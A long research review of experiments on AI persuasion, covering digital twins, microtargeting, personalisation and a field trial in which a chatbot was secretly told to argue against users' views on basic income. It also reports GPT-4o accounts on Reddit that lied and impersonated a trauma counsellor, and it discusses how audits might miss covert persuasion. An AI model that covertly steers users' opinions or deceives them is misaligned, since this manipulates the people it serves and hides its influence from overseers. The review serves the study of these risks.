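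The interviews on healthcare and housing suggest that GPT-4o struggles to predict whether a person's attitude will change. On healthcare, it was right only 49% of the time about whether a new situation would change someone's attitude, no better than a coin toss. When it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. It is usually obvious which way an argument pushes, but much harder to tell whether it will be enough to change a particular person's attitude.

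### Why a poor copy of a person may still rank messages

A campaign choosing between leaflets needs to know only which would work better. Suppose a model's prediction for each leaflet is

predicted effect = k × true effect + error.

If k is 4.9 and the errors are small, the predicted effects of leaflets that would move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points are about 5, 10 and 15 points. These predictions are about five times too large, but they still rank the leaflets correctly. A general lean in the twins' opinions also matters less, because the researcher subtracts the control group's opinions, which lean the same way.

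Mistakes about individuals can cancel out too. If each of 1,000 twins is off by about 25 points in a random direction, their average is off by only about 25 ÷ √1000 ≈ 0.8 points. But the mistakes cancel out only if they are independent, and twins that run on the same model share many of theirs. If the model overestimates how much people care about statistics, all 1,000 twins will favour the leaflet with the most statistics, and adding 10,000 more twins won't correct the error.

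Even weak predictions about individuals can help a campaign decide whom to contact. Suppose it picks the fifth of the population whose twins are most favourable to a policy. If the scores follow a bell curve, the real people behind those twins will be more favourable than average by

1.40 × r standard deviations,

where r is the correlation between twins and people. With Peng and colleagues' figures, that is 0.28 standard deviations for twins with the full survey data and 0.20 for twins with only demographic facts. Both beat picking people at random, but having everyone answer 500 questions adds less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Whether a message tailored to those people then persuades them better is a separate question.

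*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated respondents as unreliable substitutes for people and proposes using model predictions alongside human data. For example, a campaign might use a model to cut fifty drafts to five, then test those five on real people. If the model ranks messages badly, the campaign loses some good drafts, but testing can still catch a harmful one before it is sent.

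### Synthetic voters for sale

Political parties can already buy simulated focus groups. *Fake Plastic Voters* (2026), by Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and colleagues, sets out rules for using them. The rules depend on what the party wants to learn, how much is at stake and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) includes an interview with Novelli.

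Novelli's team advises against using a simulated group to study how people make sense of politics, because researchers also learn from the silence, embarrassment and body language in a real focus group. The team accepts simulations for testing a message or a position when the decision is minor and reversible, such as choosing ideas for an internal meeting. It considers them too risky for deciding whether to enter an alliance with another party.

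Novelli prefers a synthetic population that reproduces the overall mix of voters. A chatbot asked to invent a voter tends to produce an average one and to miss people with unusual views, who may influence others. Twins of real individuals might be more accurate, but they raise greater legal and computational difficulties. Writing in the campaign trade press, Greenwood (2026) accepts in *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* that synthetic respondents may make some useful predictions but considers them fundamentally different from people.

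Investors are less cautious. Peng and colleagues cite reports that Simile, a company that grew out of the interview study, raised $100 million, and that its competitor Aaru raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion. The polling company YouGov (2026) markets its own digital twins, which it says draw on continuously updated knowledge of real people. Smaller companies sell quick message tests. *"Protecting Democracy" Messaging Is Landing Differently Than Democrats Expect*, by Fish.Dog (formerly Ditto), reports what six synthetic swing voters made of the phrase "protecting democracy". Six simulated answers can suggest how voters might misunderstand a phrase, but they can't show how many real voters would.

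The best published evidence is about methods rather than these products. Three of the researchers behind the interview study, Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, co-founded Simile, and Robb Willer, who also worked on the study of 70 experiments, holds equity in it. They designed the interview study and collected its data before the company existed, and the participants' consent terms rule out commercial use of the data. The 72.8% accuracy is therefore good evidence that twins can be built from two-hour interviews and surveys, but it doesn't show how well Simile's own twins predict reactions to a new tax.

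Most organisations also have much less information about a person than a two-hour interview provides. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that published research had not yet tested twins built from the mixed records that companies already hold, such as loyalty schemes and repeated customer surveys. A supermarket's record of what someone buys might be very useful for predicting their views on a sugar tax but of very little use for predicting their views on immigration.

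Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, described a different concern to Karpas. Politicians help decide what the public thinks about. If they learn about public opinion from AI and repeat it to voters, the artificial version could start to shape real opinion. For instance, a party whose synthetic voters favoured regulation more than real voters did might campaign for new rules, believing that the public wanted them.

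## Does knowing the person make AI more persuasive?

A campaign that can predict what someone thinks still has to use that prediction to write a better message. Personalisation, which campaigns call microtargeting, means adapting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. It became notorious after the 2016 US presidential election, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements. Language models have renewed concern about microtargeting because they can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost.

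Personalisation works only if people differ in which message persuades them most, the data reveal those differences, and the campaign can find or write the right message for each person.

### When targeting beats one good message

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre. A campaign supporting the charge has tested two leaflets, and the table shows by how many points each one moves opinion.

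| Residents | "Faster journeys" leaflet | "Cleaner air" leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers (60%) | 7 | 3 |
| Non-drivers (40%) | 4 | 8 |
| Everyone | 5.8 | 5.0 |

If the campaign sends everyone the better leaflet, opinion moves by 5.8 points. If it sends each group the leaflet that works best for that group, opinion moves by

0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4 points,

a gain of 1.6. That gain exists only because the two groups respond best to different leaflets. If "cleaner air" moved non-drivers by 3 points instead of 8, "faster journeys" would be the better choice for everyone, and knowing who drives would be worthless.

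Mistakes in the data also reduce the gain. Anyone who gets the wrong leaflet moves 4 points less, so if the campaign classifies a share q of residents correctly, the average effect is 7.4 − 4 × (1 − q) points. At 80% accuracy the gain halves to 0.8 points, and at 60% it disappears. Since digital twins often capture individuals poorly, a campaign's accuracy could easily be close to 60%.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, measured the gain from microtargeting with video advertisements about an immigration bill and universal basic income. According to MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, more than 23,000 people first saw either one of many advertisements or basic information about the policy, and the researchers trained a statistical model on the results. Then more than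 5,000 new participants saw the best advertisement overall, a random one, one the model had picked for them, or only the basic information.

Targeting on a single characteristic, such as party, was as much as 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. If the best advertisement moves opinion by 2 points, a 70% gain adds only 1.4 points. The gain differed a lot between the two policies.

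Using up to four characteristics brought no further benefit. One possible reason is that small groups are hard to learn about. If 11,500 people each watched one of 20 advertisements, and four characteristics with three categories each divided them into 81 groups, about seven people in each group would see each advertisement. That is far too few to tell which one works best. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that a company selling products online learns whether each customer bought something, while a political campaign rarely gets such clear feedback.

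Some studies compare targeting with a randomly chosen message, which is an easier test than comparing it with the best single message. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used five advertisements against Joe Biden and gave the control group one at random. In the city example, random leaflets would move opinion by 5.4 points, so targeting would appear to gain 2.0 points instead of the 1.6 it gains over the better leaflet. That overstates the benefit to a competent campaign, which would already have dropped its weaker leaflet.

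### Writing to fit a person's traits

Tappin and colleagues' model chose among advertisements whose effects they had measured. A language model that writes a new message for each person usually has to predict the message's effect without such measurements.

In 2024, GPT-4 was not good at using information about a reader to write more persuasive messages. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested messages of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote on four issues. Some readers got a message tailored to as many as nine of their political and demographic characteristics, some got one tailored to the wrong characteristics, and others got a generic message. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

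| Issue | Correctly tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The average difference between correctly tailored and generic messages could be due to chance, though the generic ones were significantly more persuasive on China and NATO. Each additional characteristic used for tailoring added only 0.13 points, which was also not statistically significant.

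The NATO results suggest that the data contained useful information, because correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by nearly 5 points. But even the correctly tailored messages did worse than an untailored one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to off-putting stereotypes. Another explanation might be that the best argument for a policy is the same for nearly everyone.

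*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that many studies of demographic tailoring keep the same persuasive goal and frame it with details from the reader's background. In the city example, that would be like sending everyone the "faster journeys" leaflet with a different opening paragraph for parents and pensioners. The extra paragraph takes up space, and non-drivers still don't get the leaflet that would have persuaded them most.

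In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, perhaps because readers decided the message was meant for someone else. A campaign that tailors messages using an out-of-date voter file runs the same risk.

Two later studies had results similar to Hackenburg and Margetts'. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and the much larger *Science* study later put the benefit of personal information at less than one point. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stressed that they had tested only one model with one style of prompt, and that they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

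### Matching personality

Some experiments have found that AI messages are more persuasive when tailored to the person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages matched to people's psychological profiles, for consumer products and political causes. Of 33 tests, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. If matching had no effect, only one or two significant results would be expected.

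Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, looked at "openness to experience", a personality trait. They took 10 real political advertisements that had appeared on Facebook in the UK and used a language model to score how well each would appeal to open people. They then calculated

mismatch = |person's openness − advertisement's openness score|,

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Someone one standard deviation above average has a mismatch of 0 with an advertisement that is also one above, and 2 with an advertisement that is one below. In two samples, of 440 and 804 people, the size of the mismatch predicted how persuasive people found an advertisement.

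Some of this evidence relies on people's own ratings of persuasiveness, which is a weakness because people are poor judges of what changes their minds. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an advertisement was. Matz and colleagues did the same in some of their tests, but in others they measured outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that participants rated chatbots that shared their opinions as the most persuasive, even though those chatbots changed opinions the least. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that varying a charity chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave. A campaign that chose its messages by asking voters to rate them might therefore choose the wrong ones.

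Knowing about the targeting doesn't seem to protect people much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that advertisements matched to personality still had a persuasive advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*). Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* noticed when an AI system was using their personal circumstances, but still moved towards its recommendations.

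### Six facts in a debate

The best-known evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive in conversation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They assigned 900 people a side on a question such as whether students should wear uniforms, then had them debate it for ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

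Compared with an ordinary human opponent, GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds that a person would end up agreeing more with the other side by 81%. That figure reflects both the use of GPT-4 and the personal data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 22%, which was not statistically significant. Dividing one by the other gives

1.81 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 1.5,

so the personal data raised the odds by roughly half. This is a substantial effect, but only just significant (P = 0.04), and the comparison involves about 150 people on each side. Human opponents gained nothing detectable from the same facts.

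The format may also have favoured personalisation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. With so little space, choosing the right argument matters a lot. A chatbot that makes more than 20 claims in a conversation can include one argument for drivers and another for cyclists without knowing which the person is. This could help to explain why personal data did so little in the *Science* study, though nobody has tested this directly.

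Debating also hardened people's views in favour of the side they had to defend, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal data. In an ordinary campaign, nobody assigns voters a side to argue for, so it is hard to know how much of the advantage would carry over.

### Finding the belief behind an opinion

Age and party are weak clues to why somebody opposes a policy, so asking the person may work better. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025, since accepted by the *American Political Science Review*), Velez, Liu and Clifford had a language model interview people about an issue they cared deeply about. The model identified the "focal belief" that each person described as central to their view. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an AI-written argument against the focal belief, an argument against another relevant belief that the person hadn't mentioned, or a placebo.

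Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they addressed, and in the latest version of the study, on Patrick Liu's website, the effect was still present ten days later. But arguments against the focal belief changed people's attitude to the issue more, and for longer. A shopkeeper might oppose the city's charge because she thinks it will drive customers away. Showing her that the air is dirtier than she thought may correct a mistake without changing her position, while evidence about trade in other cities might change it.

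This result can be reconciled with the *Science* study. A chatbot in an open conversation usually hears the person's reasons within a turn or two, so giving it those reasons in advance adds little. Knowing them should help more with a letter or an advertisement, where the sender gets only one attempt. *Annie, Are You Okay?* adds that knowing someone's starting position also helps a persuader, since it shows whose views could shift the most.

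Velez and Liu found an even larger benefit from knowing which issue a voter cares about most. They compared AI-generated audio advertisements for a candidate with an advertisement about affordability that was one of the most effective of the 2024 election. Tailoring to the voter's top issue raised support by more than 10 percentage points, about a quarter of the effect of sharing the voter's party, while tailoring to demographics or personality had mixed effects.

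The election was hypothetical, and a candidate can talk about hospitals to one voter and crime to another, while most lobbying campaigns can't change the subject for each person. A manufacturer fighting a pesticide rule has to talk about pesticides, and can at most link them to food prices for one person and farm jobs for another. The advertisement also told voters something new and relevant, that this candidate cared about their issue, so its success may have little to do with clever psychology.

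Personal arguments can also backfire if they are hostile. In earlier work that Liu co-wrote, GPT-3 produced arguments against people's most deeply held positions. People's views became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

### Matching moral values

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, tried to personalise a whole conversation. In November 2024 they gave 2,877 Americans a questionnaire about five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half then had about six exchanges with GPT-4o, which was told to argue for transgender rights by appealing to the values each person held most strongly. The others had no conversation.

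The conversation increased support by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, and made people feel 4 or 5 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale. A week later the effects were smaller and no longer reliably different from zero. In the conversation group 12.2% of people dropped out, compared with 1.5% in the control group, which could have inflated the effects if those who disliked the topic left. The immediate effects remained after the usual statistical corrections for this, but under worst-case assumptions only the effect on people's intention to act remained.

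The experiment had no generic chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether the moral matching helped. The transcripts also show less matching than planned. GPT-4o emphasized fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the person valued. It used both of a person's top two values in 36% of conversations, one of them in 48% and neither in 16%.

People whose top two values both came up in the conversation did warm by about 5 points more than people for whom neither came up. But the model talked about fairness to nearly everyone, so the well-matched people were largely those who already valued fairness, and they may be easier to persuade about transgender rights. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for people's values, ideology and initial feelings, but they still treat the association as suggestive. The *Science* study did have a generic comparison, and it found that appeals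 to people's own moral values made chatbots slightly less persuasive.

### Memory and familiarity

Most of these systems got their information about a person from a form and had only one conversation with them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person.

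People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Closeness grew by about the same amount in all three groups over the five days, so it evidently didn't depend on the chatbot remembering anything.

After the first session, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too early feels intrusive. That can't fully explain the result, because the memory version had no stored information to use on the first day. It had only the same instructions to personalise as the questionnaire version, so the instructions themselves may have made its advice less appealing. The gap narrowed later in the week, particularly for the questionnaire version.

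Two other results suggest that a chatbot with memory could gain influence gradually. The rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, and in the final test they accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions. Both findings come from exploratory analyses without correction for multiple comparisons, so they need to be replicated. If they are, a chatbot that remembers people would collect more useful information for persuading them over time.

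*Tailored to you* studied personal advice from a chatbot with no political goal. Researchers have tested whether demographic facts, personality scores, moral values, issue priorities and stated reasons make AI more persuasive, mostly in a single sitting. They have not tested how well a chatbot could persuade someone by drawing on a year of their conversations about work, money and family, or whether people who had relied on it for that long would give more weight to its view of a new tax. A five-day study with strangers' questionnaires provides little evidence on either question, and the modest gains from knowing someone's age and party provide even less.

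## How much of the effect survives in everyday life?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. People normally use chatbots for other things, and Velez and colleagues tested whether an assistant could change people's views while they used it for those things. Their field experiment ran from June to October 2026 and mainly studied covert persuasion. The earlier figures for open conversations about universal basic income also come from this experiment.

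The researchers built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and had web search and a voice mode. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up, fewer than one in a thousand. For four weeks participants got used to the chatbot by doing small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in it rose a little, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

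Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- Covert persuasion (1,422 people): a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the person's existing view of basic income.
- Control (1,106 people): the chatbot had no such instruction.
- Open persuasion (632 people): the chatbot had no such instruction, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

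The hidden instruction let the chatbot bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or automation. It could do so at most once per conversation, with only a sentence or two of argument. The researchers chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have a firm view of it and it fits easily into questions about work and money.

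| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant because Velez and colleagues preregistered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. The 1-point shift on the yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance (interval −1.6 to 3.7). Seven weekly surveys during the experiment found no detectable effect and no sign of one building up, although they included only one question about basic income instead of three.

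### Why rarity isn't the whole explanation

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested financial topics on its home page, for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had come across basic income at least once, but the chatbot had raised it in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

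Some of those mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people it reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This calculation assumes the instruction changed opinions only through those conversations. If the hedged mentions also had some effect, 0.07 is slightly too high.

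If rarity were the only problem, the people reached would have moved by 0.36, like those who had the open conversation, and the group's average would have been

0.36 × 0.51 ≈ 0.18.

The actual average was about a fifth of that. About half the people never heard the argument, which accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion. The remaining factor of five arises because the argument had so little effect on those who did hear it.

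The covert arguments were short, which probably explains much of the factor of five. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. A chatbot that makes one remark about basic income while helping someone with a budget can't present the amount of evidence that seems to persuade people in experiments.

Secrecy was probably not the main problem. In the earlier test on social media, the chatbot also hid its purpose, but participants had been instructed to discuss that subject, and their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the effect had shrunk to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant.

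Time may also explain part of the gap. People rated basic income minutes after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a covert remark. Among people whose conversations had included an opening for such a remark in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. Among those with an opening in the last seven days, it was 0.09. This pattern is only suggestive, because people who had talked about money or work just before the survey weren't a random group.

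A fairer comparison would also measure the open conversation's effect some weeks later. Velez and colleagues planned another survey after four weeks but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that 57% remained after five weeks. At those rates, the open conversation's effect would fall from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.21, which is four to six times the covert effect instead of ten.

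Hearing more arguments did not seem to persuade people more, though the evidence for this is weak. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The top third later heard 1.87 persuasive arguments on average and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third were no more persuaded. If every argument had the same small effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference.

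The direction of the argument mattered somewhat. Opponents of basic income moved by 0.057 and supporters by 0.022, the reverse of the pattern in the open conversations. The chatbot slipped in arguments for the policy more easily, and its arguments against the policy often began by conceding its advantages. A business group trying to turn people quietly against a new benefit might have the same difficulty.

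### What users noticed

Even these brief remarks slightly changed how people saw the chatbot. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group agreed more that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 each). All four differences were barely statistically significant. By comparison, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade than the one in the control group's final conversation, so most people evidently did not notice that the covert version was trying to persuade them.

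Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that covertly persuades its users risks losing them, but the evidence for this is mixed. Neither trust in the chatbot nor the number of messages people sent fell detectably. However, participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay that ordinary customers wouldn't have.

A chatbot that pushed harder would probably put more people off. The researchers took 437 opening messages from covert conversations and generated the replies that an openly persuasive chatbot would have given. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored these 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert replies. This is only a prediction of how users would react, but it suggests that changes that would make a covert chatbot more persuasive would also make it more annoying and easier to catch.

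### Would a determined persuader do better?

Some features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would usually be. Participants were paid to keep talking, the home page steered them towards economics, and basic income doesn't divide Americans neatly by party. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The chatbot had one cautious instruction and no training in persuasion. Participants had used it for only four weeks, and they had been told in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them wary. A company could also steer its users in a general political direction instead of on one policy. That would give it far more chances to influence them, but it would also produce far more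 biased answers for outsiders to find.

Training for persuasion would probably not have closed the gap by itself. In the *Science* study, the best method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, and those models had whole conversations in which to use it, an opportunity the covert chatbot mostly lacked. The covert chatbot experiment did not test the means of influence an AI developer has besides a system prompt.

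The effect of familiarity is harder to judge. People who trusted the chatbot before the experiment moved by 0.060 and the others by 0.021, but the difference could well be due to chance. If it is real, an assistant that someone has relied on for years might have considerably more influence than a new one.

### What it costs to persuade one voter

A company with its own chatbot already has people's attention. A lobbying group usually has to buy it. Chen and colleagues built their analysis around this problem, using an idea from the political scientist John Zaller: people have to receive a message before they can accept it. The effect on a population is therefore

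share of people who receive the message × effect on those who do.

A survey experiment sets the first number at 100%.

In December 2024, before their work with newer models, Chen and colleagues had some people discuss in-state tuition for illegal immigrants with a Claude chatbot and showed others a three-minute video of a teacher. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, but the increase had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. In a separate experiment covering three policies, the chatbot did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements.

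The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to chat, and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. Running the chatbot cost about 5 cents a conversation, so each one cost

199.74 ÷ 55 + 0.05 ≈ $3.68.

If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74 ($3.68 ÷ 0.05). The table shows the same calculation for two other ways of finding people and for an unskippable YouTube advertisement.

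| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen's team used the 1%, partly because real-world campaign effects are so often minimal, but assumed the chatbot's whole effect would survive.

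With these figures, the advertisement's cost per persuaded voter is simply $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives. It is $100 at 1% and about $7 at the experts' median of 14%. The advertisement becomes cheaper than every version of the chatbot once slightly more than 2% survives. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14%, a voter persuaded through the unpaid Meta invitation would cost

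3.68 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $526.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made the chatbot look more effective than it is, and their transcripts support this, because people who arrived through Meta engaged less than people on Prolific. But in their later experiment, newer chatbots were clearly more persuasive than an advertisement on the same tuition question, by about 50%. An advantage of that size would cut the chatbot's cost by a third, which matters far less than the choice between 1% and 14%. The ranking in the table is therefore not a reliable guide for a campaign's budget. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports a policy in a survey five weeks later, and nobody observed how these people voted.

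Scale is another obstacle. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta invitation with the $1 payment, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. That is 0.88%, so the average effect on everyone who saw the invitation would be

0.0088 × 5 ≈ 0.044 points,

almost the same as the 0.05 assumed for everyone who saw the YouTube video. A conversation that is a hundred times as persuasive gains nothing if only about one person in a hundred will have it. Showing the invitation to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 supporters, by the researchers' estimate, and even that may be too high because people are more willing to respond to a university than to a campaign. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 supporters nationally. Spread over more than 3,000 counties, that is about 35 users in each, so a hospital chain fighting a county ballot measure would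 have almost nobody to talk to.

### How often do people discuss politics with a chatbot?

Persuasion would cost much less if people brought up politics with chatbots themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations with Claude over one week in late September. In the United States, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, a broad category that includes academic research and help with government services. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

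Other figures are similar. In the basic income experiment, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterm elections, 0.3% immigration and 0.04% abortion. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* defines politics more narrowly than Anthropic does and puts it at about half a percent of American conversations, next to home furnishing in a ranking of 189 topics. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

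These percentages count conversations, and what matters for persuasion is how many people ever have one. Suppose someone has 50 conversations a month, each with a 0.51% chance of being about an election. The chance of at least one in the month is

1 − 0.9949⁵⁰ ≈ 23%.

The real share is probably lower, because a few people interested in politics must account for many of the conversations. Velez and colleagues add that these people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

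Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the share six weeks earlier. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures.

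For lobbying, the most relevant conversations are those in which voters ask an AI how to vote on ballot measures. An interest group is more likely to care about a measure on rent or insurance than about who becomes president, and voters have no party label to guide them on such measures. Someone who asks for a recommendation the night before voting is also already giving the question the attention that campaigns struggle to buy, and has little time to forget the answer.

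### Where are the real-world effects?

Simon thinks it is easier to make an AI persuasive than to get someone's attention and then shift a view they may already hold firmly. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including its useful forms. For example, a health service that wants people to stop smoking has as much trouble getting them to talk to its chatbot as a tobacco company would.

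Tadepalli goes further and argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion, the effects should already be visible. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had changed many minds, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters, and few voters replied. Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

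This is reasonable evidence against very large effects, but it can't rule out modest ones. Advertisements usually have an effect of a point or less, and an effect that small from AI-generated ones would be undetectable within a polling error of four points. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the spending. The test also has little bearing on the chatbots in the experiments, which persuade through long conversations that hardly any campaign managed to have. OpenAI could report only the influence operations it caught, and its first report dates from 2024, before most of the models that now beat expert persuaders were released.

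Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and may not hold their views strongly. The basic income experiment fits this description. People in the covert group barely changed their views after eight weeks of passing remarks, while similar voters in another group changed theirs a lot after one proper argument.

#### Small effects in close contests

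Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. If 1% of all voters switch sides in a referendum, the margin changes by two points, enough to reverse a result of 50.9 to 49.1. But a chatbot reaches only its own users, so if a third of voters used the persuasive chatbot, the margin would change by about two-thirds of a point. The 1% is also very uncertain, and it came from people who were paid to chat at least ten times a week about whatever they liked, on a platform that nudged them towards the relevant subject. Covert persuasion might therefore decide a very close vote, but no organisation could rely on it to do so.

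#### Persuasion that nobody sees

Successful covert persuasion would leave little evidence, so its apparent absence is weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests. In the basic income experiment, someone reading the covert group's conversations at random would have had to read about 87 to have a 95% chance of finding even one mention of basic income, and one mention would not have looked suspicious. Velez and colleagues reply that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could find it by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers change. That should work well if the chatbot treats everyone alike, but less well if it argues only with people who hold a particular view.

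Linch, who shares the general scepticism about real-world effects, describes a covert test that succeeded. Researchers in Zurich ran anonymous AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated written arguments, had put the same model at about the 78th percentile, but the two tests measured different things, so the gap means little. The accounts also lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. They did persuade real people outside a survey, though on a forum where those people had asked for arguments.

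#### More people asking

Exposure may also grow. According to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity was under 0.5% of the use of its products that year and rose to just over 1% shortly before the vote. The 5% on Election Day in 2026 covers only one day of American conversations in Claude's consumer app, so it can't be compared exactly with the 2024 figures. But Anthropic reports that more people used Claude during these midterms than during any earlier American election, so the number of political conversations almost certainly rose.

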